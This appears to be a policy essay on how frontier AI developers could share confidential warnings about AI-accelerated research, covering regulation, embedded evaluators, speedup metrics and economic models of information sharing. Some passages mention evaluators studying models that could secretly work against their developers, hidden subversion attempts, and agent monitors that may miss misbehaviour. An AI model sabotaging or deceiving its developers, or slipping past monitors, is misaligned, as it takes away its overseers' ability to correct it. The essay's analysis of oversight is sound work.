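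New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. State officials revised it to follow California's law closely, including on internal use and trade secrets, but it gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office to oversee AI developers within the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The department has long experience reading confidential reports from reluctant companies, but not judging AI research.

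The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to mentioning speedup, because it lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that signatories should consider. Signing is voluntary, but developers can do it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Signatories assess the risks of weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and report to the European Commission's AI Office. Officials must protect the trade secrets they receive, and companies publish summaries only where these are needed to assess or reduce the risks.

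The EU rules have a gap for models used internally. Developers must report to the AI Office when they put a model on the European market, but the Act's preamble generally excludes models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others. A company that kept its best research model in-house could claim this exclusion. Officials could argue that a model used to build the company's next product is essential to that product, but they would first have to know the model existed.

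Under mandatory rules, a company's lawyers tend to report only what matches the legal definitions, and a speedup currently matches very little. Even clear duties lead to disputes. Kahn notes that a watchdog group accused OpenAI in September of violating SB 53. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which would hardly affect a company worth hundreds of billions. Lawmakers could improve the definitions by adding a speedup threshold, but companies would still measure their own speedups.

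### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work inside a company with access similar to its own staff's, which addresses the problem of a company reporting on itself. Until recently, evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the most severe risks can arise while a company is using a model internally. Tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which happened much earlier in development. The same argument applies to a research speedup, which a company could achieve with a model it never releases.

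Anthropic has gone furthest. On October 15, 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR staff received company hardware, office space and access to tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, though the company can ask for redactions only in narrow categories such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture.

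METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three access tiers. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* explains that evaluators in the middle tier see less but can also publish freely, while those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. METR can say publicly what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified.

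METR assessed research speed under a different arrangement, which began earlier in the year. Its researchers studied internal data and interviewed employees for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR still published its overall conclusions. A later assessment under the October terms might contain more of the evidence, depending on how broadly Anthropic interprets the exception for model architecture.

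This assessment is the closest thing so far to an acceleration warning, and it reached the public and Anthropic's rivals on the same day. Anthropic's report, published in August, had said the company was below its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes a post in which Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, on her reading, Anthropic had already crossed that threshold.

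OpenAI's program is more limited, and its first assessments are not about the pace of research. On November 16 it signed agreements with four assessors, Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI says the first assessments will focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers.

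The terms at OpenAI are also stricter. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, although Apollo can say when OpenAI has refused. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the program but concluded that it did not meet Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's employee-like access. The program may still grow, since OpenAI calls it a first phase. In the White House accord, Google and Meta made a smaller commitment to hire outside auditors.

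Musk has proposed something closer to an ISAC. In a July interview with The Economist, he suggested that developers give competitors early access to their models so that those companies could look for security risks before release. Rivals would be knowledgeable reviewers, but testing a model that is about to come out would teach them little about how it had changed its developer's research, and they would have a commercial interest in what they found.

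Critics of embedded evaluation point out that there are very few evaluators. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to the examiners that regulators place in large banks. Krell replied that banks get whole teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He said six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents, though he would still rather have the arrangement than not.

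The arrangement also depends on the companies' goodwill, since no law requires it. Participants in *ModelTalk*, a ChinaTalk podcast discussion, worried about METR's "monopoly on trust" and doubted that the plans would survive without legislation. The American Conservative questions METR's independence, saying that the non-profit gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. It also says that Anthropic is paying Accenture, another of its evaluators, $1 billion over five years.

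These are fair reasons for wanting more than one evaluator. But METR doesn't accept payment from the companies, although they give it model access and computing credits. Its November findings also embarrassed Anthropic shortly before a planned stock offering, whereas a captured evaluator would probably have agreed that the August report was accurate. Payment is a bigger concern with Accenture, which has much more to lose by offending its client.

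Evaluators also tend to see one company at a time, so they can miss what a comparison would show. This depends partly on how the evaluation is designed. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and non-public information, including trends in their pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company, then published a joint report after each company had approved what METR could disclose about it. No company had to show its information to a rival. METR's role was close to that of the neutral agent that *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* proposed, except that METR reported to the public. METR designed the exercise to be repeated, but a company that didn't like the results could decline to take part again.

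### Employees who raise concerns

A company's staff may know about a speedup that its managers would prefer not to report. Some have resigned to speak. Besides Coxon, Jon Benton left Anthropic in late August or early September and criticized AI companies for "underinvesting in safety". Resigning gets attention, but it ends the employee's access to information, and it is a lot to ask of someone who has only noticed that experiments are finishing sooner.

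SB 53 bars developers from punishing current employees responsible for assessing or managing safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger to public safety arising from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The EU extends its general whistleblower protections to people who report violations of the AI Act, and its AI Office has a confidential reporting tool.

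These protections help less with reporting a speedup. An engineer who thinks research is going three times as fast usually hasn't seen a violation or a specific danger, so a lawyer could not promise that the law would cover a report. An engineer outside the safety teams might not count as a covered employee. SB 53's new protections also don't cover telling a journalist or a counterpart at another developer, and an informal ISAC warning would amount to the latter.

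Embedded evaluators could give these employees an easier option. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. An employee can mention a worry informally, without accusing anyone, and METR can check it against internal data. The option is weaker at OpenAI, where Apollo needs confirmation before it can publish what employees say.

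### What a confidential channel would add

After METR's assessment, the public knew roughly how much faster Anthropic was improving its models and that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, but it had not seen most of the evidence. Anthropic would be unlikely to share that evidence through a channel among developers, because it is what Anthropic least wants its rivals to have.

A channel could give rivals earlier notice. METR thought that Anthropic's models might have crossed the early warning threshold by mid-July, and the public learned this on November 5, almost four months later. Anthropic had written its own, less certain estimate in the private report by August. If it had sent that estimate to its rivals then, they would have had it more than two months before everyone else. An evaluator could remove much of this advantage by publishing a short notice as soon as it reached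 a conclusion and publishing the evidence later.

A channel could also cover companies whose pace no outsider is examining. No evaluator is known to have published an assessment of research speedup at OpenAI, Google or Meta as detailed as METR's at Anthropic. Researchers at those companies could tell one another within days whether they were seeing the same jump, which would help show if one company had made a discovery or the whole industry was accelerating. Public reports that come out months apart and use different measures can't do this well. METR's joint exercise could, if it ran more often and the companies kept agreeing to it.

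## What a warning would contain and whether it could be checked

All three kinds of channel need developers to state their speedup in a form that other people can understand and check. Banks can do this with threat indicators because a malicious address is the same at every bank. Anthropic and OpenAI have published several figures on how much AI contributes to their research, but most measure something other than speedup. A reader who treated them as speedups could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

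### How a speedup differs from a threat indicator

| | Threat indicator | AI research speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Who detects it | A security team, often with software that flags it automatically | Nobody directly. Staff have to estimate it from surveys, test results and records of experiments |
| How precise it is | Exact, since an address or file signature either matches or doesn't | A range, which depends on what the company counts as progress |
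| How fast it ages | Often within days, when attackers switch addresses | Within months, when a better model arrives |
| Whether recipients can verify it | Yes, by searching their own records | No, unless the sender opens its records |
| What it reveals about the sender | That someone attacked it | How productive its research is, and perhaps why |

An analyst at a bank can find an indicator of a cyberattack in an afternoon, but no single employee of an AI developer sees the whole speedup. An engineer notices that she finishes code sooner, and the staff who run the computing clusters notice a longer queue of experiments. Someone has to combine these observations into an estimate of the speedup. METR spent about 11 weeks on its assessment of Anthropic, although the company's own staff would have a head start.

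An indicator becomes useless once attackers abandon it, whereas an old speedup figure is probably too low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assessed Anthropic's February report, covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models but not the newer Claude Mythos Preview. In a July note, METR (2026) cited Anthropic's claim that its overall speedup with Mythos was "well short of" 2. By August, Anthropic wrote in its private risk report that a speedup above 2 was plausible.

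The biggest difference between cyber threat warnings and warnings of AI research speedup is how easily recipients can verify them. If a center circulates a false indicator of a cyberattack, members search their records, find nothing and lose a few minutes. A developer that hears of a rival's threefold speedup can only compare the claim with its own experience. If its own speedup is 1.5, it can't tell whether the rival is mistaken or ahead.

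### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

In September 2026 Anthropic introduced its R&D Automation Index, an estimate of how much of the company's AI research Claude does. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL3, AI "collaborates", meaning it can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

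Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* puts the starting point at 1% in March, a small difference compared with the size of the rise. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and Anthropic rated none of it AL5.

Anthropic based these shares on Slack messages and other internal documents, and had its own models rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of standard methods and the risk of using AI to judge AI's work. The jump may also depend on where the scale separates AL3 from AL4. If many tasks were already near the top of AL3 in February, a modest improvement in Claude could have moved them all to AL4 at about the same time.

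Anthropic believes other developers could reproduce the index with outside validation (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). That would make it easier to compare companies on who does the work, but not on how fast it goes.

The same month, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern". Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that does clearly specified research jobs for a human supervisor, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours as a day. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at OpenAI's customer prices.

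These figures measure how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out. Agents can run overnight and in parallel, so their total hours can be high even if much of what they produce is useless. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

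OpenAI was also running more experiments per researcher than at any time since its records began in January 2025. But its computing power had grown a lot in the same period, so AI can't account for the whole increase. OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to rise more slowly than these measures because other bottlenecks remain.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that hours worked by interactive AI agents outnumbered employees' hours 6 to 1 by August. That study covered more of the company's workforce, including sales and contract staff, while OpenAI counted only its research organization. A rival comparing Anthropic's 6 to 1 with OpenAI's 3.1 to 1 might wrongly conclude that Anthropic's research had accelerated twice as much.

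Counting code is a worse measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each of its engineers was producing eight times as much code as before, and says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. METR's July note suggests some reasons. AI may write more than twice as many lines as a person would for the same function. It may also speed up low-stakes code more than twentyfold, although that code might be only 5% to 20% as valuable as normal code. If all the extra code were of this kind, eight times as much code would be worth only 1.35 to 2.4 times the original output.

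METR's time horizons measure a model's abilities but not how a company uses them. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart, with an estimate of at least 16 hours. But METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the measure is least reliable for the models most likely to cause a speedup.

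Testing models on longer tasks may not solve this. The newsletter Understanding AI notes that goals can change during a project lasting weeks or months, and that people may disagree at the end about whether the work was good. Researchers struggle to judge human workers on such tasks too, so they have little to compare the models with.

### Three meanings of "twice as fast"

A warning might refer to levels that developers currently define in different ways. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's threshold as compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". OpenAI's "High" level for self-improvement is a model that helps researchers, compared with 2024, as much as giving each of them an excellent mid-career engineer as an assistant. Google DeepMind's framework recommends strong security for models that could significantly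 accelerate AI development. A company could meet one of these definitions without meeting the others.

"Twice as fast" can mean several things, depending on the baseline. Anthropic's threshold compares the company's pace with AI progress from 2018 to 2024. In its November assessment, METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had a year earlier. A speedup of 2 compares a company's pace with what it would be without AI.

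The speedup from AI can differ a lot from the increase in research pace over the past year. Suppose AI was already making a company's research 1.3 times as fast a year ago, and the company's pace has since doubled. If AI caused the whole increase, the speedup from AI is now 2.6. If the company also hired many more researchers, they caused part of the increase and the speedup from AI is lower. A warning would therefore have to state what the current pace is compared with.

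### Why the measures disagree

Most published figures describe one part of research, such as writing code, while a speedup describes the whole. Suppose a project used to take 100 days, of which researchers spent 50 writing code and 50 waiting for experiments to finish. AI makes the coding ten times faster, so it now takes 5 days. The experiments still take 50, so the project takes 55 days and goes only 1.8 times faster. In general:

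speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the fraction of the original time spent on the work AI accelerates, and s is how many times faster AI makes that work. In the example, f = 0.5 and s = 10. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the project would still take 50 days, for a speedup of 2.

Under Amdahl's law, the steps that aren't sped up limit how much faster the whole process can go. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic ran into this limit when human code review became the bottleneck. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their Claude agents produce.

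The formula is an approximation because it treats the slow part as fixed. Reviewing takes longer as agents produce more, which would make the true speedup lower. But researchers with plenty of AI help might plan their experiments better and need fewer of them, which would make it higher.

In AI research, the main split is between labor and compute, the chips that run experiments. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* measures AI's help by how many times faster a company's employees would have to work to be equally useful without AI. It says that speeding up labor fivefold would not necessarily make research five times faster. METR guesses in its July note that overall research will go twice as fast once researchers are about 3.5 times as productive. Those two numbers imply that f is 0.7 in the formula, though METR may have reached its guess another way.

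One figure put the productivity gain from Mythos for Anthropic's employees at 4 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimated about 1.55 times, with low confidence, and suggested that reasonably informed employees were closer to 1.5 than to 4. With f at 0.7, a gain of 4 becomes a speedup of 2.1, and a gain of 1.55 becomes 1.3. A company might therefore announce that it had passed a threshold of 2 if it believed the higher figure, but would have nothing to report if it believed the lower one.

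The formula also shows how a warning could come too late. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could automate most research tasks while one activity that still needs people, such as setting the research direction, limits overall progress. If AI does its share 100 times faster, the speedup rises from about 9 to about 50 as f goes from 0.90 to 0.99, but a measure based on the share of automated work would rise by only nine percentage points.

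### Why the share that Claude leads is not f

Anthropic's 26% cannot be used as f in the formula, because it is a share of the work that Anthropic rated, while f is a share of the time that research would take without AI. Using 26% anyway, with s = 10, gives a reassuringly low speedup of 1.3, but the figure does not support that estimate.

A two-week wait for a training run probably leaves little trace in Slack, so the index may give it almost no weight, even though the formula counts it in full. Agents also do work that nobody would have done before. If a team's agents start writing 20 optional reports a week, AI leads a larger share of the work, but none of the team's original tasks takes less time.

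The index also leaves out how much AI helps with tasks it doesn't lead. AI led 26% of the work and either led or collaborated on more than 90%, so it collaborated without leading on roughly 64%. Suppose, generously, that these shares were shares of time and that tasks led by AI went ten times faster. The same index value would then fit an overall speedup of 1.3 if collaboration saved no time, 1.8 if it made tasks 1.5 times faster, and 2.9 if it made them three times faster.

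### Whether the acceleration feeds itself

A constant threefold speedup is less alarming than a twofold speedup that causes further speedups. Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. A software improvement that halves the compute a model needs lets the company run twice as many AI researchers, but new ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of the software's efficiency takes less time than the last if doubling the total research effort more than doubles efficiency, and more time if it less than doubles efficiency.

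Outside researchers disagree about whether software progress alone would accelerate AI progress. Chan and colleagues cite Eth and Davidson, who explore whether it could lead to ever-faster AI progress. They also cite Erdil and Barnett, who argue that automating AI research alone probably won't accelerate progress, and Whitfill and Wu, who argue that frontier experiments need both compute and thinking, so more of one doesn't replace the other. Ho and Whitfill found problems with both the data and the models used to study the question.

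A developer could not settle this before sending a warning and shouldn't wait for full automation either. METR criticized Anthropic's February report partly for overlooking the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI could do all of it. A useful warning would give several dated estimates, so recipients could see whether the increases were getting larger.

### What companies could report

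Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures and rate how sensitive each would be to share and how feasible it would be to collect. These are the ones most relevant to a warning:

| Measure | What it would show | Sensitivity | Feasibility | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in compute efficiency | How much less compute a fixed test score needs each year | Low to moderate | Moderate to high | Doesn't show whether AI caused the improvement |
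| Staff survey | How much faster researchers think they work | Low | High | Subjective |
| Researchers' use of time | Whether they are moving from doing research to directing AI | Low to moderate | Moderate | Company priorities can also change it |
| Distribution of compute | How much goes to the company's own agents | High | Moderate to high | Companies may classify uses differently |
| Compute's share of research spending | Whether spending is moving from people to machines | Moderate | High | Larger training runs also raise it |
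| AI's role in major decisions | How far AI influences training runs and release plans | High | Low to moderate | Subjective, and ignores the quality of the decisions |
| AI subversion incidents | How often AI tries to sabotage or deceive its developers | Moderate to high | Low to moderate | Models may hide some attempts |

Compute efficiency looks like the best basis for an acceleration warning because it tracks progress directly and leading companies may be willing to report it as a sign of strength. A company would still have to estimate how much of the improvement in efficiency came from AI, perhaps by combining this measure with the others. Surveys are easy to share, partly because they reveal little.

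Chan and colleagues acknowledge that most of the 14 measures show automation that has already happened. A notice that a company is nearing a level would have to rely on forecasts or on tests of what models can do, which predict real research poorly.

OpenAI and Anthropic already both use methods from Epoch AI. Epoch wrote a detailed list of AI research tasks because the standard US occupational database describes them too vaguely, with entries such as analyzing problems to develop solutions. OpenAI used that list to sort its agents' work, and Anthropic's index uses Epoch's automation scale. If both companies classified tasks the same way, recipients could at least tell whether two warnings were about the same kind of work.

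A warning should probably also cover oversight, because a speedup is more dangerous if people can't keep up with it. Anthropic has published some figures on this. According to The Business Times, the company's main internal platform was running roughly 30,000 research and engineering agents at once in August, and its monitoring system blocked about one in 47,000 of their decisions. Mint reports that a separate system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and that people looked at about 50. These numbers are hard to interpret, because a low blocking rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses things.

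### An illustrative warning

The following notice is invented, including all its figures.

- Sender: Company A, a frontier developer.
- Period: July to September.
- Speedup: 2.4, with a likely range of 1.7 to 3.2. The estimate for the previous quarter was 1.6.
- Comparison: what the same staff and chips would have achieved without AI.
- Main evidence: the compute needed to reach a fixed score on Company A's private tests now halves every four months. It halved every nine months before researchers began using agents.
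- Other evidence: 60 researchers estimated in a survey that they work three times faster.
- Main doubt: Company A's computing power grew 40% during the quarter, which may explain part of the improvement.
- Cause: agents now design and launch small training experiments without approval.
- Forecast: a speedup of 3 by March, if the trend continues.
- Oversight: people reviewed 35% of the code changes that agents made, down from 80%.
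- Outside check: an evaluator has reproduced the main evidence but has not seen the survey.
- Request: recipients should say within 14 days whether they see a similar increase.

The line about the cause would help rivals the most and is the least necessary for a warning. A TLP label limits who may receive a document but doesn't remove anything from it, so Company A or the center would have to write a separate version for each audience:

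| Label | Readers in this example | What they would see |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | One named person at each of the other developers, on a call | The whole notice |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | Staff at those developers who need to know | Everything except the cause and Company A's name |
| TLP:AMBER | The same staff, and any clients who need the information to protect themselves | "A developer reports a speedup between 2 and 3. Check that people still review what research agents do." |
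| TLP:GREEN | AI safety researchers and evaluators, if the sender defines them as the community | "At least one developer reports a speedup above 2", with an explanation of the method |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | "The center has raised its acceleration level from 1 to 2." |

Under RED, a research director who heard the full notice could not repeat it to her chief executive without Company A's permission, even though the chief executive would decide whether to slow down. Company A would therefore need to invite the people who make such decisions or give permission in advance.

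### What recipients could check

Recipients could test parts of the notice themselves. Putting the survey's threefold gain into the formula with f at 0.7 gives a speedup of 1.9, which is lower than Company A's 2.4 but within its range, so the two estimates roughly agree. Recipients could also apply Company A's method to their own models to see whether their compute efficiency had started to improve faster. Neither test would show that Company A had reported its own numbers correctly.

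An evaluator inside Company A could rerun the tests on its old and new models. Chan and colleagues also suggest that companies hire outside organizations to collect some data, such as researcher surveys, with standard methods. But nobody can observe Company A without AI, so even an evaluator with full access would have to estimate how fast its research would go without it. The closest substitute is an experiment in which some people do research tasks with AI and others without it. Chan and colleagues rate this as moderately feasible, but recruiting skilled researchers is expensive, and the tasks may not resemble the company's real work.

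### Hiding one sender among five

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop systems for confidential reporting, possibly as industry-wide aggregates. They suggest starting with compute use, spending, AI's role in major decisions and subversion incidents. An average over five developers could reveal a lot about any one of them, unlike an average over thousands of banks.

Suppose five companies report speedups of 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1.6 and 3.2, and a center tells them the average, 1.8. The company at 1.3 can use its own figure to work out that the other four average about 1.9, so at least one rival must be well ahead of it. News about recent models might help it guess which. If four of the companies pooled their figures, they could calculate the fifth exactly. If only two companies reported, each could calculate the other's figure.

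The average also obscures the most important fact, that one company has reached 3.2, and the median of 1.5 obscures it even more. Aggregation protects companies by concealing unusual reports, which include acceleration warnings.

The center could instead announce only that one of its five members had passed a speedup of 2. Each of the other members could rule itself out, leaving four candidates. Company A could answer questions without revealing itself only if the center's staff relayed the messages. The center could wait until a second company had passed that level, but the warning might then come too late to be useful.

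Company A should therefore assume that its rivals will identify it, and leave out anything it could not accept them knowing. Removing its name would mainly protect it if the notice leaked, because journalists and investors would find it harder than its rivals to identify the sender.

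## Whether rivals would report early and truthfully

A developer in Company A's position would have to choose to send such a notice. It could instead wait for better data, say nothing, or report whichever estimate suited it. Economists began studying these incentives soon after the first ISACs opened, and in most of their models rivals share too little unless something rewards them for sharing. In practice, the sharing of cybersecurity information has been uneven and has often depended on a few contributors. Nuclear plant operators and airline pilots have done better, for reasons that only partly apply to AI developers.

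### Free riding on other firms' reports

*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two firms that belong to a center like an ISAC. Each firm decides how much to spend on security, and more spending lowers its chance of a breach, with diminishing returns. When a firm shares what it learns, part of its spending also protects the other firm. If it spends $8 million and shares a quarter of the results, the other firm is protected as if it had spent another $2 million itself.

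Both firms gain if the center can force them to share. In the simplest version of the model, each firm can replace a dollar of its own security spending with a dollar of the other firm's shared spending. Each firm then cuts its spending until it is as well protected as before, so it faces the same risk of a breach at lower cost. In other versions, a firm's security can rise or fall, but its total expected cost (breach losses plus spending) always falls.

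Problems arise when each firm chooses how much to share. A firm that shares more allows its partner to spend less, and then gets less useful information back. The table below shows this with numbers from one of their examples, in which Firm 1 can share a quarter of its security work and Firm 2 can share half. Each firm's protection is the same in every row, so only the spending matters.

| Who shares | Firm 1 spends | Firm 2 spends |
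|---|---|---|
| Both | 6.9 | 6.3 |
| Only Firm 2 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Only Firm 1 | 10.0 | 5.5 |
| Neither | 10.0 | 8.0 |

Firm 1 saves 0.9 by keeping quiet while Firm 2 shares. If Firm 1 keeps quiet, Firm 2 spends 8.0 whether it shares or not, so any small drawback to sharing, such as embarrassing a manager, would stop it. Together the firms spend 18, when they could have spent about 13. Gordon and colleagues conclude that firms will share nothing without an additional incentive.

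The researchers suggest that the center could charge each member for the losses that other members actually suffer, and give it a fixed refund equal to the losses those members would expect if everyone shared fully. A member that shared fully would pay nothing on average. However, the center would need to know every member's losses and how spending affects each member's risk, and the researchers treat a center with that much information as an extreme case.

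Several of the model's assumptions fail for AI research speedup. The model deliberately leaves out competition by assuming that a firm's profits don't depend on whether the other firm has a breach. The paper notes that a firm that gained from a rival's breaches would have a further reason not to share. Frontier developers compete in the very activity that a speedup warning describes, so sharing would hurt them more than it hurts the firms in the model. A speedup also causes no measurable loss at the other members, so the center would have nothing to charge for.

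The model is too pessimistic because its two firms decide only once. Five developers would deal with one another for years and could stop informing a member that never reported. That threat probably explains some of the sharing in real ISACs. But it works only if the others notice that a member is withholding reports, and a developer hiding a speedup looks the same as one with nothing to report.

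### Competition as a reason to share

*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) adds competition to the model and reaches a more hopeful conclusion. Two firms selling similar products choose how much to invest in security and how much security information to share, and then set their prices. Sharing is costly because the information might leak and frighten customers. In January 2003, for example, Next Generation Software Services cut its ties with CERT, a government-sponsored reporting center, which it accused of passing its information to third parties.

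Firms benefit from sharing because customers trust both firms more when they know the firms cooperate on security. If Firm 1 shares more, customers want more of Firm 2's product, so Firm 2 raises its price. Firm 1 can then raise its own price with less fear of being undercut. The firms therefore share some information but never all of it. They share more when their products are close substitutes, because price competition hurts them most then. Larger firms also share more, since they spread the benefit over more sales.

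In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, firms benefit more from sharing information when they are large and sell close substitutes, as frontier developers do. But this result depends on the sharing reassuring customers. If one firm's sharing reduced demand for the other's product, neither firm would share anything in a symmetric equilibrium. Customers never hear about a confidential warning of a speedup, so it can't reassure them.

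The firms in this model also compete on price, and their products don't change much. Frontier developers compete largely on whose model is better. A developer would be unlikely to help a rival build a better model in exchange for slightly higher prices.

Reciprocity might carry over to AI developers. In the model, when one firm shares more, the other wants to share more, and sharing is higher when the firms join one after another, because the first commits itself before the second decides. A developer that started reporting its speedup on its own might therefore draw in others. Anthropic's early commitment to embedded evaluators, which OpenAI then promised to match, roughly fits this pattern, although both companies made their promises in public.

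### Whether the figure would be true

The firms in both of these models can stay silent but can't lie. *Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Ziv, 1993) studied firms that can send misleading information and proved that they always will. Two firms make the same product, and each knows only its own costs. Each reports its costs to the other, and then both decide how much to produce. A firm does best to produce less when its rival has low costs and will produce a lot. So both firms want to appear to have low costs, whatever the truth is, and neither can believe the other.

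Ziv assumed that outsiders can't check the figures because they come from a firm's internal accounts, which nobody audits for this purpose. A speedup estimate would be even harder to check.

A high speedup is like a low cost, since a rival that learns of either would expect the sender to be a strong competitor. Developers would exaggerate their speedups if rivals responded to warnings by falling back, and understate them if rivals responded by racing harder. A developer might also understate its speedup to officials who could restrict it and overstate it to investors or recruits. A recipient that didn't know which motive was stronger wouldn't know whether to adjust the reported figure up or down.

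The only real case to go on is Anthropic's August report. METR thought the estimate in its public version was too low, which suggests that developers lean toward understating. But a company might be franker, or more boastful, with its peers than with the public.

A developer could mislead its rivals without lying. If its honest estimates of its speedup ranged from 1.7 to 3.2, it could choose a cautious method that gives 1.9 and conclude that it had not reached the reporting level of 2. Its staff might not notice that they preferred that method because of the result. Measurement rules that all members agreed on before anyone had a speedup to report would reduce this problem but not remove it.

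Ziv's solution was to charge each firm a fee that rises as its claimed costs fall, so that claiming low costs is worthwhile only for a firm that has them. The firms lose much less if they pay these fees to each other than if the money is wasted. To apply this to speedup, the center would first have to know whether developers were tempted to overstate or understate it. A fee for reporting a high speedup would deter exaggeration, but it would also discourage the warnings the center was set up to collect.

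*Communication in Cournot Oligopoly* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2012) describes a cheaper solution that uses a neutral third party. In its example, the price of a product is 3 minus the total amount that two firms produce. Each firm's cost per unit is 0 or 2, and a low-cost firm always produces as much as it can. Suppose this limit is 0.9 units and each firm has a 70% chance of having low costs.

If the firms talk directly, a high-cost firm will lie and claim to have low costs, because a high-cost rival will believe it and cut production. Lying raises the firm's expected profit from 0.035 to 0.069.

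Now suppose both firms report privately to a mediator, who makes an announcement only if both say their costs are high. A high-cost firm that tells the truth still expects a profit of 0.035, because it can infer what its rival will do from whether there is an announcement. If it lies, it can't infer this and has to guess how much to produce. Its expected profit then falls to 0.032, so honesty is now slightly better.

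An AI center could apply the same idea by rewarding reports with information. A neutral agent might tell members whether anyone else had passed a speedup of 2 only if they reported having passed it themselves. A developer would then have to admit its own jump to find out whether the jump was industry-wide. This improves on the simpler proposal, in which the agent tells every member the same thing, because members could not get the information without reporting.

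However, the advantage of honesty in the example is small, and it disappears if the chance of low costs is below about 63%. A developer that cared more about its lead than about learning what its rivals were doing would still keep quiet. Goltsman and Pavlov mention a possible precedent, the Sugar Institute, whose confidential handling of members' data may have encouraged honest reports. The Institute was a cartel of US sugar refiners between 1928 and 1936, so this precedent would not ease a developer's legal concerns.

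### What Automated Indicator Sharing collected

The largest body of data on voluntary cyber sharing comes from the US government. CISA started Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) in 2016 as a free service that passes threat indicators between companies and agencies by computer, and Congress has had inspectors general review sharing under the 2015 sharing act every two years. The figures below come from the Department of Homeland Security inspector general's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025). The last column includes recommended defensive measures as well as indicators.

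| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Items shared (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4.6 |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 |

Participation fell by 65% between 2020 and 2024, yet the volume in 2024 was close to its peak. Most of the swings came from single contributors. In 2022 a federal partner that had supplied about 9 million items stopped taking part, which cut the collection for federal agencies by 99%. A private cybersecurity platform joined in March 2024 and supplied 83% of that year's federal collection and 89% of the public one. All other contributors together supplied about half a million items to the public collection.

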